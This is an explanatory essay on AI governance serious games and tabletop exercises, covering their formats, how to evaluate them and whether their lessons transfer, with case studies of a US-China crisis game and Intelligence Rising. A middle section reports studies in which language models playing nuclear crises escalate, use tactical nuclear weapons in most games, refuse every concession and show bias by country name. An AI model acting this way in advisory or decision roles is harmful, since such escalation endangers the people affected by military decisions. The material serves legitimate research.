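# Serious games and tabletop simulations for AI governance: what they teach decision-makers and how far the lessons carry over to real institutions

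## What these exercises are and what it means for a lesson to transfer

A serious game is a game meant mainly to teach, train or study a problem rather than to entertain. In serious games about AI governance (the laws, policies and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence), officials, executives and researchers make decisions in a simulated future. Examples include Intelligence Rising, a role-play of the race to advanced AI, and the two-hour Day After AGI exercises from RAND, an American policy research institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though definitions differ.

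Wargames took shape in Prussia in the late eighteenth century as a way to teach military strategy, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), and later designers extended them from troop movements to diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. The word usually means a simulation of conflict or competition in which the players' decisions change what happens next. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses it more loosely, for any reality-based decision-making game with human players, so a wargame can be about a flood or a software failure and have no opponent.

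Most sessions run as a series of turns. A facilitator, who runs the exercise and leads the discussion, gives the players roles and describes a situation. The players confer and decide what to do, often under a time limit. Some designers use a forced choice from a fixed list of options, while others allow open actions, which the players invent themselves. Someone then decides what the players' choices lead to, a step called adjudication, and the next turn starts from the new situation. After the last turn, the facilitator holds a debrief, a structured discussion in which the players work out what they learned. Government exercises normally also produce an after-action report, a written record of what happened and what should change as a result.

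### Length, preparation and adjudication

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, distinguish three formats.

| | Decision game | Tabletop exercise | Multi-day wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time | One to two hours | Longer than a decision game | Several days, sometimes more than a week |
| Preparation | The least of the three | More than a decision game | Months, up to a year or longer |
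| Adjudication | Usually none; at most, outcomes fixed in advance | Often a single facilitator, sometimes with structured rules | A team of adjudicators (a "white cell"), plus facilitators and note-takers |

Longer exercises yield more detailed information, but a week of senior people's time is hard to get, and most teaching games are tabletop exercises. These are also open to people without the skills for a technical exercise. In cybersecurity, *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes tabletop exercises as much less demanding to run than hands-on drills on a simulated network, and relevant to less technical staff such as IT managers. The same reasoning applies to a minister or a company lawyer in an AI crisis.

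Adjudication probably affects what players can learn more than length does. In a decision game, the players' choice usually doesn't affect what happens next. The facilitator asks why they made it, and anything they learn comes from that discussion. When choices have consequences, players also learn from those consequences, which the adjudicator determines. If a referee rules that an AI treaty collapses after one violation, the players experience a fragile treaty, whether or not real treaties are fragile.

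How much freedom players have also matters. In an essay on military education, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, describes the "mini-game", which lasts ten or fifteen minutes and has simple rules and often a single decision from a short list. Because the instructor has designed everything in it, the game conveys the intended concept reliably, but players add little of their own. In an open role-play, players draw on their experience and teach one another, but the instructor can no longer check everything they learn. Designers faced the same choice in the 1950s, when two RAND divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game", one with fixed rules and one with free play.

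The names of exercises are a poor guide to how they work. The US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion of problems that a facilitator puts to the group, and a game as an exercise with rules, and with consequences that either follow a script or depend on the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, but it is a game by these definitions. In HAIWIRE, an open-source exercise that Hogan and Brennen describe, participants draw a random incident involving AI, say how they would respond, and then draw a series of random complications. It is also called a tabletop exercise, but it is effectively a decision game, because a full game can take as little as twenty minutes and no response affects the next card.

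### Teaching the players, or learning from them

A designer may want a game to teach its players something, or may want to learn something by watching how the players behave in their roles. Avin and colleagues claim both purposes for their role-play, training professionals and exploring possible futures. Wanting both is reasonable, but problems arise when people mistake success at one for success at the other.

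A game can persuade its players of something while producing almost no evidence for it. For example, a designer who believes that races between AI companies end in accidents might write rules under which racing raises the chance of an accident. Players who race and suffer an accident may go home persuaded, but researchers learn almost nothing because the designer built that result into the rules. In other games, researchers might learn a good deal about how two teams misread each other's signals, while the players learn nothing because nobody tells them what went wrong.

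Research also requires conditions that a single teaching session with one group of officials rarely meets. *Parson* (2007), a post on the blog A Horse of Peas, summarises a 1996 book chapter by Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy and negotiation. Parson thought simulation games unsuitable for most experiments because complex ones are hard to repeat under controlled conditions. Bartels makes a compatible point about the US Naval War College, whose games between the world wars influenced the tactics of the Pacific campaign. The new ideas came from running games many times over years, with altered roles, rules and starting positions, and with a standing staff who analysed the results between runs.

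Bartels has proposed four types of games that aim to inform policy. Hogan and Brennen explain them by whether the research aims to understand a problem or address it, and whether it is at an early or a mature stage. *System exploration* games are for early work on understanding a problem, and experts play them so that researchers can draw out their mental models of it. For example, chip engineers and diplomats might play through an export ban to establish which firms and agencies matter. Once researchers understand the problem better, they can use *alternative conditions* games, which they run in different circumstances, such as with and without a hotline between Washington and Beijing, to compare the players' decisions. *Innovation* games are for the early search for a response, and players use them to develop a new option that breaks with current practice. *Evaluation* games test an existing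 response, perhaps a draft plan for AI incidents, and judges measure what the players do against a standard. Researchers use all four types to gather data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat teaching as a separate use of games, and place Intelligence Rising mainly in that category.

Is AI governance a suitable subject for role-play in the first place? Parson gave three conditions, which Avin and colleagues adopt:

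1. The key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
2. The options open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

AI governance easily meets all of these conditions. Whether a company delays a risky model depends on what its rivals and two or three governments do. Nobody has a complete list of what a government could do about a dangerous model that has already spread. A serious incident would involve ministries, AI developers, cloud providers and foreign allies at once. Avin and colleagues add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that people expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict. AI meets those as well.

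But these are conditions for choosing the method, and a game can meet all of them and still teach the wrong lessons. The second condition even makes teaching harder, because when the options are poorly known, the designer doesn't know the right answer either and can't use it to correct the players. Parson was therefore doubtful about using simulations to teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem, and saw more value in using them to prompt new ideas. The blog replies that a game might be worthwhile just for making a decision-maker pay attention to a neglected threat, which is fair if the designer has judged the threat correctly.

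### Four levels of evaluation

People who evaluate training commonly sort its effects into reaction, learning, behaviour and results, a scheme that goes back to four articles Don Kirkpatrick published from November 1959. According to *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kayser Kirkpatrick, 2009), he supplied the four words but did not call them levels. The definitions below follow Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2024). In the invented example, a ministry runs a tabletop exercise about the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned.

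- *Reaction* is how far participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant to their jobs. The officials fill in a form and rate the afternoon highly.
- *Learning* is how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. More of them can say after the exercise than before it which agency has the legal power to investigate a theft of weights.
- *Behaviour* is how far they apply the training once they are back at work. Five months later a company reports a suspected theft, and an official who played rings that agency within the hour.
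- *Results* are the outcomes that the organisation wanted. The ministry now contains such thefts sooner than it used to.

Evidence is scarcer for items further down the list. Participants can fill in a reaction form in five minutes, but nobody can measure how fast a ministry contains thefts until some occur. It also becomes harder to isolate the exercise's contribution. Kirkpatrick Partners attribute results to the training together with "the support and accountability package" around it, so a ministry that rewrote its procedures in the same month could not attribute any improvement to the exercise alone.

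The definition of learning refers to *intended* knowledge, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. The intended lesson of a fire safety course rests on a long record of real fires, but the intended lesson of an exercise about AGI is the designer's best guess. A test written by that designer will show whether the players absorbed the guess, but not whether it is right.

### Near and far transfer

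Psychologists call the step from learning to behaviour transfer, meaning the use in one situation of something learned in another. Transfer is near when the new situation is much like the training, and far when it differs in content, setting or time. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute the lack of agreement to studies that mean different things by "far", and set out nine dimensions along which the distance between training and the new situation can vary.

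Three of the nine dimensions of transfer concern the content of the lesson: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the improvement shows up as speed, accuracy or a different approach, and whether the learner is prompted to apply the lesson or must notice unaided that it applies. The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity (such as play or work), the social setting, and the medium (such as talk or writing).

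The official who learned to call the right agency early shows near transfer by doing so again in a second exercise the following week, when another group of thieves strikes another company and the same colleagues are in the room. Two years later, the official might be alone at a desk, reading a long email about a hospital's AI system that has begun to give odd advice. There has been no theft, nobody has announced an exercise, and the right agency is a different one. To act early here, the official must have kept the principle and dropped the details, and must recognise without help that the principle applies.

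Many combinations lie between those two, and a lesson may survive a long delay but not a change of subject. Barnett and Ceci therefore consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions but note that critical conditions remain untested. A questionnaire at the end of a session tests only very near transfer. Most AI exercises are meant to prepare people for situations that differ from the game on nearly every dimension, since the systems in the scenario may not exist yet and the crisis may come years later, in an office, with real careers at stake.

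### Four links between an exercise and a prepared government

"This exercise prepares governments" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four:

1. The scenario resembles the real problem in the respects that matter.
2. The players learn something true from it.
3. They use what they learned when the occasion comes.
4. Their institution lets them act on it.

Parson's chapter contains a forerunner of this chain. Parson wrote that anyone who uses simulations to instruct decision-makers assumes three things: that the game's insights are true, important and fairly lasting; that in practice they aren't outweighed by other factors that the participants understand better than the analysts; and that decision-makers would act differently if they grasped those insights. The second assumption is easy to overlook, but an official who ignores a game's lesson may simply know more than its designer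 about what a parliament will accept.

If the claim needs all four links, its probability is the product of each link's probability given that the earlier ones hold. As an illustration, if each of these probabilities is 80 per cent, the claim's probability is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). An exercise can therefore look sound at every step and still be more likely than not to leave a government unprepared.

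A lesson may not transfer because the game doesn't resemble the real situation. For example, the scenario may have a single company far in the lead, while the real crisis involves a dozen, one of which has released a model that anyone can download. Some lessons would still apply, such as whom to telephone, which is useful to know in most emergencies, but lessons about strategy are less likely to carry over. Even a realistic scenario can teach something false if the referee makes a bad ruling or a confident player has a mistaken theory. Bartels warns that play can deeply reinforce incorrect ideas, and recommends activities after the game to find and fix them. Parson assigned that job to the debrief, where participants test the game's insights against their own knowledge and experience. A true and relevant lesson may still go unused because people forget it, change jobs, or do not recognise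 the situation when it arrives.

The last link depends largely on things other than the players' thinking. Claude Garcia and colleagues studied strategy games in environmental policy, and Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Three ways games can break sustainability deadlocks* (2022) sets out their argument that a game can transform something only if the session takes place, it changes the players' mental models, and the players act on the change. Players without the power to shape policy fail at the last step. "Having farmers play will not change farming subsidies", they write, and students will not change laws. Seniority helps but may not be enough, since a minister who understands the problem can still lack the legal authority, staff or money to deal with it. Evidence for this link therefore has to come from the institution's own records, and it has to show institutional uptake, meaning a lasting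 change in plans, powers, staff or budget that someone can trace back to the exercise.

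## Fixed options and a running clock: a US–China crisis game

The easiest way to compare how different people handle a crisis is to give them all the same list of options. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did this with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as American officials facing a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The Stanford researchers wanted to know whether facts about a new AI weapon affected the experts' decisions. They also ran the game with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether the models would decide as the experts did.

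### How a timed turn works

A timed forced-choice turn needs a briefing, a list of options, a deadline, a rule for turning several opinions into one answer, and a new situation to follow. As an invented example, suppose that forty teams of five officials each play a government's emergency committee. An AI laboratory has told them that its unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. A rival expects to release a similar model in six weeks. The teams have ten minutes to pick one option:

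- A: let the laboratory release the model on schedule, and monitor its use.
- B: ask the laboratory to wait thirty days.
- C: order it to stop, under emergency powers.
- D: share the test results with allied governments before deciding.

After two minutes, each official privately marks a choice. The team then talks and submits a joint answer. If it misses the deadline, it gets option A, because option A is roughly what happens when a government does nothing.

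The designer changes one fact between teams. Twenty teams read that one in ten of the laboratory's warnings turns out to be false, and the other twenty read that four in ten do. Twelve teams in the first group order a halt, compared with six in the second. If the designer assigned the teams at random, only the false alarm rate or luck can explain the gap. Luck is a plausible explanation, because a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would turn up about one time in nine even if the false alarm rate made no difference.

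The private choices show disagreement that a team's joint answer hides. In one team, two officials mark B, two mark C and one marks D, and the team submits B even though three of its five members wanted something else. But neither the private choices nor the joint answer shows why officials chose as they did. One official may have picked B expecting the laboratory to comply, and another because ten minutes was too short to find out whether emergency powers cover software. A team that wanted to send government engineers to repeat the test had no way to say so. The designer would need another group of teams playing without the clock to learn whether a day to think would have changed the choices.

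If each of the four options led to its own next briefing, three turns would produce 4³ = 64 different stories and five turns would produce 1,024, far more than anyone wants to write. A designer can let several options lead to the same briefing, or can ignore the choice and give every team the same one. Ignoring the choice suits research because all the teams then face an identical second turn, but they lose whatever they would have learned from the consequences of their decisions.

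### The crisis near Taiwan

In a crisis game by Lamparth and colleagues, players act as deputies on the US National Security Council, which advises the president in foreign crises. The game's introductory slides, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), set the crisis in 2026, after months of tension over American arms for Taiwan. Boats from China's maritime militia manoeuvre dangerously close to a US carrier group and fire light weapons at a helicopter, without causing casualties. The American crews are too stretched to track every threat, so their commander asks for permission to switch on an AI defence system that ranks targets and can fire without a human decision. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

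In the first move, a team recommends rules for opening fire by ticking any of seven statements, which range from holding fire no matter what to letting the AI both choose targets and shoot. Whatever the team advised, the second move begins after the president has used the AI system and it has killed Chinese militia crew. The team ticks its responses from a list that includes diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and attack, and describes its plan and desired outcome in its own words. The choice is only loosely forced, because teams can tick as many boxes as they like, and a team that ticks both diplomacy and attack may mean several different things.

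In Bartels's scheme this is an alternative conditions game. Three facts varied at random between teams.

| Fact | One version | Other version | Effect on the experts' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI weapon | Judges threats correctly 70–85% of the time | 95–99% of the time | None detected |
| Crew training | Basic, mostly on computers | Extensive, including under high stress | None detected |
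| China's reaction to the deaths | Claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan | Protests, calls for calm and pulls its boats back from the carrier group | Choices changed |

Surprisingly, the weapon's accuracy made no detectable difference to what the experts recommended, even though the worse version misjudges 15 to 30 of every 100 threats and the better one only 1 to 5. If that held in general, years of work on making a weapon more reliable would have little influence on the people who decide whether to use it.

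But 48 teams is a small number. If 24 teams saw each version and about half of all teams ticked a given box, the true difference would have to be around 40 percentage points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The study would probably miss an effect of 15 points, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis. So the experiment gives good evidence that China's behaviour affected the experts, but only weak evidence that accuracy and training did not. The results also can't be used to rank the three facts by importance, because China's reaction came in a different move, with a different list of options.

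The experts were fairly consistent from one move to the next. After aggressive choices in the first move, the probability of aggressive choices in the second was 94 per cent, compared with 65 per cent after de-escalatory ones. These figures depend on how the researchers sorted the options. In the second move, they counted twelve of the fourteen options as aggressive, including foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, and only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, so a team that ticked boxes at random would look aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is subjective, and they use it only to compare groups of players.

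These results all concern decisions during play. The study was designed for research, not training, so it gives no evidence on whether the 214 experts learned anything or later did their jobs differently. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, still runs games about AI and escalation. The journalist Joshua Keating describes playing one in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). He reports that the capabilities in the scenario seemed futuristic when Schneider started, and he expects officials to face such decisions in a real conflict before long.

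### The same game with language models

The 2024 study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long superseded. A single model received the briefing and descriptions of six imaginary players, wrote out their discussion, and then selected the team's options. The researchers ran eighty simulated games for each set-up, ten for each combination of the three facts.

The models' choices looked fairly similar to the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten, and GPT-4o nine. Like the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to China's behaviour but not detectably to accuracy or training, while GPT-3.5 responded to training as well. Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were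 also more inclined to let the AI weapon pick targets for a human to shoot at.

The discussions were much less convincing. The imaginary players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue their way to agreement. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or in other runs as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. The models were not simulating a committee, but someone who saw only their choices might have concluded that they were passable substitutes for one.

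The models also chose more actions, and more aggressive ones, when they wrote out a discussion before answering than when they answered directly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the discussion brought the level of aggression closer to the experts' but moved the number of actions further from theirs.

Other work from the period found both escalation by language models and simple ways to reduce it. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models play every country in a simulated world. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used one small model in a rebuilt version of that game, in which eight countries choose from 27 actions over 14 days. Adding an instruction of fewer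 than fifty words to think privately about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of the model's output cut it by 48 per cent. The original score therefore depended at least partly on the instructions.

A team at George Mason University added new events to the Hoover scenario and ran it in December 2023 with both a human committee and GPT-4. Human staff played China against each separately. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, report that the human committee was more aggressive. It threatened force, launched cyber attacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 favoured diplomacy and defence. China backed down against the committee, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, island groups that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, as a first step towards invasion. One game is weak evidence, especially as the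 people playing China weren't fully separated from the human committee. Still, the result counts against the general claim that models are more warlike than people.

### Newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in a majority of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing.

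Models escalated less in a study that asked them single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, though nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. A long contest between two models may lead them to escalate, or Payne's scenarios may simply have been more desperate. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

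Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sound reasoning about national doctrine, but the benchmark includes no human answers to compare it with.

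Country names still affect some of the latest models. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of the player's own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern, so even a large effect may hold for just one model.

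League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, in a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, both in the first version and in a second that gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

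League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' character. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training text, which they think contains much about the logic of coercion and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't settle the matter. Their set-up differs from Payne's in at least two ways, with free-form moves and no set goals. All three of their versions used free-form moves, so the change they observed is some evidence about the effect of objectives but not about the effect of a fixed list of moves. Testing the list's effect would require running the same crisis with the same objectives, with and without the list.

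Models can also be too calm. In a November 2025 game, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from NATO countries. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that specialists on Russia found its moves coherent but too rational, since it never made a direct nuclear threat and showed none of the volatility they expect from the Kremlin. The instructions included a penalty for escalation, which probably explains some of this restraint.

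Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that language models will never replace human players, who bring grudges and forget things, as real decision-makers do. "Never" is too strong given how fast models are improving, and later models may well simulate a quarrelsome committee better than GPT-4 did. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, makes the more practical request that nobody use a wargame with language models to inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. It already seems safe for a designer to have models play a draft game a thousand times overnight, to find ambiguous wording and options the models never pick, before inviting the officials.

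### What a list leaves out

Fixed options let researchers count answers without interpreting them and change one fact at a time. Players can't avoid a decision by promising to consult all stakeholders unless the designer has included that option. Jensen and colleagues add that the format resembles part of real crisis decision-making, in which planners draw up several courses of action for a leader to compare.

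But a fixed list limits players to the options its author thought of. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, remarked that however rigorous your analysis, you cannot draw up a list of the things that would never occur to you. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 proposed evacuation and humanitarian aid plans, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The committee members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. A list of options written beforehand by the same people would probably have omitted those ideas.

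Jensen and colleagues measured the problem by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of answers on other subjects, and then wrote what they would do instead. Most of the 40 alternatives were not very new, since at least one of two expert coders matched 28 of them to the option that the same model usually chose. The proposals mainly combined options or attached conditions to them. On arms control, where the only options listed were cooperation and refusal, models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

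This is a serious gap for games about AI, because so much of the subject consists of conditional promises. A government might halt a dangerous model if its rival halts too and lets inspectors in. None of the four options in the invented turn allows for that, so a committee that wanted it would have to choose between B and D, and the record would misrepresent its preference. A blank line for "something else" would be easy to add and would show how often this happens. Players may still not seriously consider an option that is listed, as the eight unused concessions in Payne's games suggest.

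The evidence on teaching is thinner. The US Army War College tried wargames with strict rules and a set order of events in one of its courses on China. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, describes the results as mixed and warns that such games can become unrealistic or obscure the lesson with their rules. A short list of options avoids most of the burden of rules but makes the game less realistic. It may also teach officials to wait for a list of options, when in a real emergency someone has to write it.

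### What a deadline does

Designers add a clock because real crises have one. In laboratory experiments, time pressure changes how people decide as well as how fast. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson reported in 1988 that people choosing between gambles under time pressure worked faster, looked at less of the information, and more often compared the options one feature at a time. In the invented turn, a hurried committee might skip the false alarm rate, and the clock could then hide an effect the designer was trying to measure.

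Time pressure can make people more cautious, depending on what they stand to gain or lose. In experiments that Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann published in 2013, people who stood to gain avoided risk with or without a time limit. When they stood to lose, they took risks if they had time but avoided them if they were hurried. When a gamble mixed gains and losses, the effect depended on how the experimenters described it. If this carries over to crises, the wording of a briefing could determine whether time pressure makes a team more or less cautious. But these were individuals making quick choices about small sums of money, and a committee with a chairman and ten minutes to decide may behave differently.

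A deadline inside the story is different from a limit on thinking time. Twelve of Payne's 21 games had a final turn that the models knew about in advance. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline, on a scale where the use of nuclear weapons begins at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

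GPT-5.2 had no less time to think in the deadline games, but its incentives changed, because a player losing on the last turn won't face later consequences for a gamble. Human players who know that turn three is the last face the same temptation, which a designer can remove by not announcing the number of turns. The Stanford experiment can't show how limited thinking time or a known last turn affects players, because it varied the weapon, the crew and China's reaction, but not time.

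### Students and officials

Officials are hard to recruit, so researchers often use students instead. Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave the same counter-terrorism problem to American students and to military officers, and reported in 2006 that more than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while over 90 per cent of the officers wanted to act. On that evidence, a game played by students would be a poor guide to what officers would do.

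Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, later reviewed 48 experiments run on both political elites and the public. The two groups mostly responded similarly when the experimenters changed a fact, and Kertzer concluded that his colleagues had exaggerated the gap between them. The findings are compatible, because two groups can make different choices on average and still respond to a change in the same way. Students could therefore help show whether a higher false alarm rate makes people less willing to order a halt, but they would be a poor guide to how many cabinets would order one.

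### Browser games, and a missing trial

The *AI Governance Strategy Game*, a forced-choice game that anyone can play in a web browser, casts the player as the hero of a race to AGI who must allocate the world's resources so that humanity survives. The player sets the world's difficulty and the level of political support, then chooses a general strategy, institutions, regulations and technical controls from set options. The game has no clock and moves through layers of policy rather than dated events.

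This game seems useful as an introduction to the vocabulary of AI governance. But the player decides for the whole world, so the game does not meet Parson's first condition for role-play, that several agents' decisions interact. A player can set up an international agency with a click, without any government refusing to join. In other browser exercises, a language model writes the story and judges the player's moves, which allows more surprises but makes it harder to compare two people's games.

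These games could still produce good research cheaply. A developer could show different players different versions of one sentence and compare thousands of choices, whereas the Stanford team had 48. But the players would be volunteers of unknown background with nothing at stake.

No timed forced-choice AI game for policymakers or executives appears to have a published controlled evaluation of what its players learn. The Stanford experiment was controlled, but it compared versions of a scenario, and everyone in it played. Testing what the game teaches would require a comparison group that doesn't play. Sixty officials might be enough to detect a large effect. Half would play the timed game, and the other half would spend the same hour reading its briefings and options, because reading about an AI crisis may teach officials as much as playing one. A month later, all sixty would respond to an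 unfamiliar AI incident without a list of options, and judges who didn't know who had played would grade the responses.

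## Intelligence Rising: a role-play of the race to advanced AI

Players of Intelligence Rising invent their own moves. A team playing China can propose a treaty, bribe engineers at an American company or blockade Taiwan, and the facilitator decides on the spot what happens. The game covers about a decade of rivalry between governments and technology companies. It usually ends when a team tries to build "radically transformative AI", which the designers define as AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

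The idea for Intelligence Rising came from a three-person role-play that Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, joined on a visit to Oxford in 2017. In the first version, players could choose any role and attempt anything, so results depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". To keep play realistic, they gave players the rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the real leader would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing. From 2019 the designers fixed the teams, their resources and the path of technical progress, but left policy open. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now manages the game.

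### How a turn works

There are usually four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. Each turn represents two years. According to the designers' introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a turn takes about half an hour and a game lasts four to six turns. A turn goes like this:

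1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team writes down two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its researchers to projects. All teams commit before any of them learns what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator resolves everything at once, rolling dice where success is uncertain. Teams hear the results of their secret moves privately.
4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world and updates the scores.

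Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and draws on these scores to carry out its policies. An attack on a rival's servers uses cyber power, for example, and a campaign to attract foreign scientists might use soft power.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which earlier inventions unlock later ones. One branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. An early invention might unlock automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. The fourth and last level contains two transformative systems. One is AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, a broad collection of services without a single agent in charge. New products also create "concerns",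 such as disinformation or unemployment, which reduce a shared global stability score unless somebody deals with them.

The dice are six-sided, and a five or six counts as a success. In the 2020 version, a project got one die for each unit of research talent a team assigned to it. If one success is enough, a project with one unit of talent works a third of the time, and a project with three units works about 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³).

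A team wins if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops a transformative system without sufficient safety measures. The facilitator judges how safe the system is, and then another dice roll normally decides whether the measures were sufficient. The slides list no way for all four teams to win together.

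### A treaty that failed

The facilitator and several players of one online game wrote accounts of it. The player running China had played before and put large resources into secret cyber operations from the first turn. Meanwhile, the American team spent six years of game time negotiating the "Singapore Agreement", under which each government would stop its own company from developing more capable AI and all safety research would be public. One draft also committed China to give up a point of cyber power and stop hacking. China's player left that line out of the next draft, and the American player, hurrying to finish the turn, signed without noticing.

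The treaty did not cover companies that nobody was playing, and the facilitator ruled that these kept advancing. China's lead in cyber power then brought it close to winning. To prevent that, the Americans agreed to let Alphabet breach their own treaty by researching autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet instead publicly researched human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI.

China attacked Alphabet with military force and cyber weapons, leaving the company with one unit of talent. Alphabet still rolled for AGI and failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China won because its cyber network survived. China then spent years checking its own transformative system before deploying it.

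A fixed list of options probably could not have produced this story, but open actions also give the facilitator a lot of power. China's player recalled the facilitator saying in a private call that other countries would condone a military strike. The facilitator later wrote that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its project secret, and that the move had come as a surprise. A different ruling at either point might have prevented the war.

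One of the American players was unnerved at having given up on cooperation so easily, and also blamed the rules. Because the game offered no joint victory, gambling on Alphabet's AGI seemed better than letting China win.

### What the facilitators remember

The main published evidence about the game is the 2025 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in the journal *Futures*. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Its findings are the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and write the study.

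Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately listed answers to three broad questions, then met to group them. This is a reasonable way to collect expert impressions, but it can't establish how often anything happened. The study mostly uses phrases such as "in most games" and "quite a few" instead of numbers.

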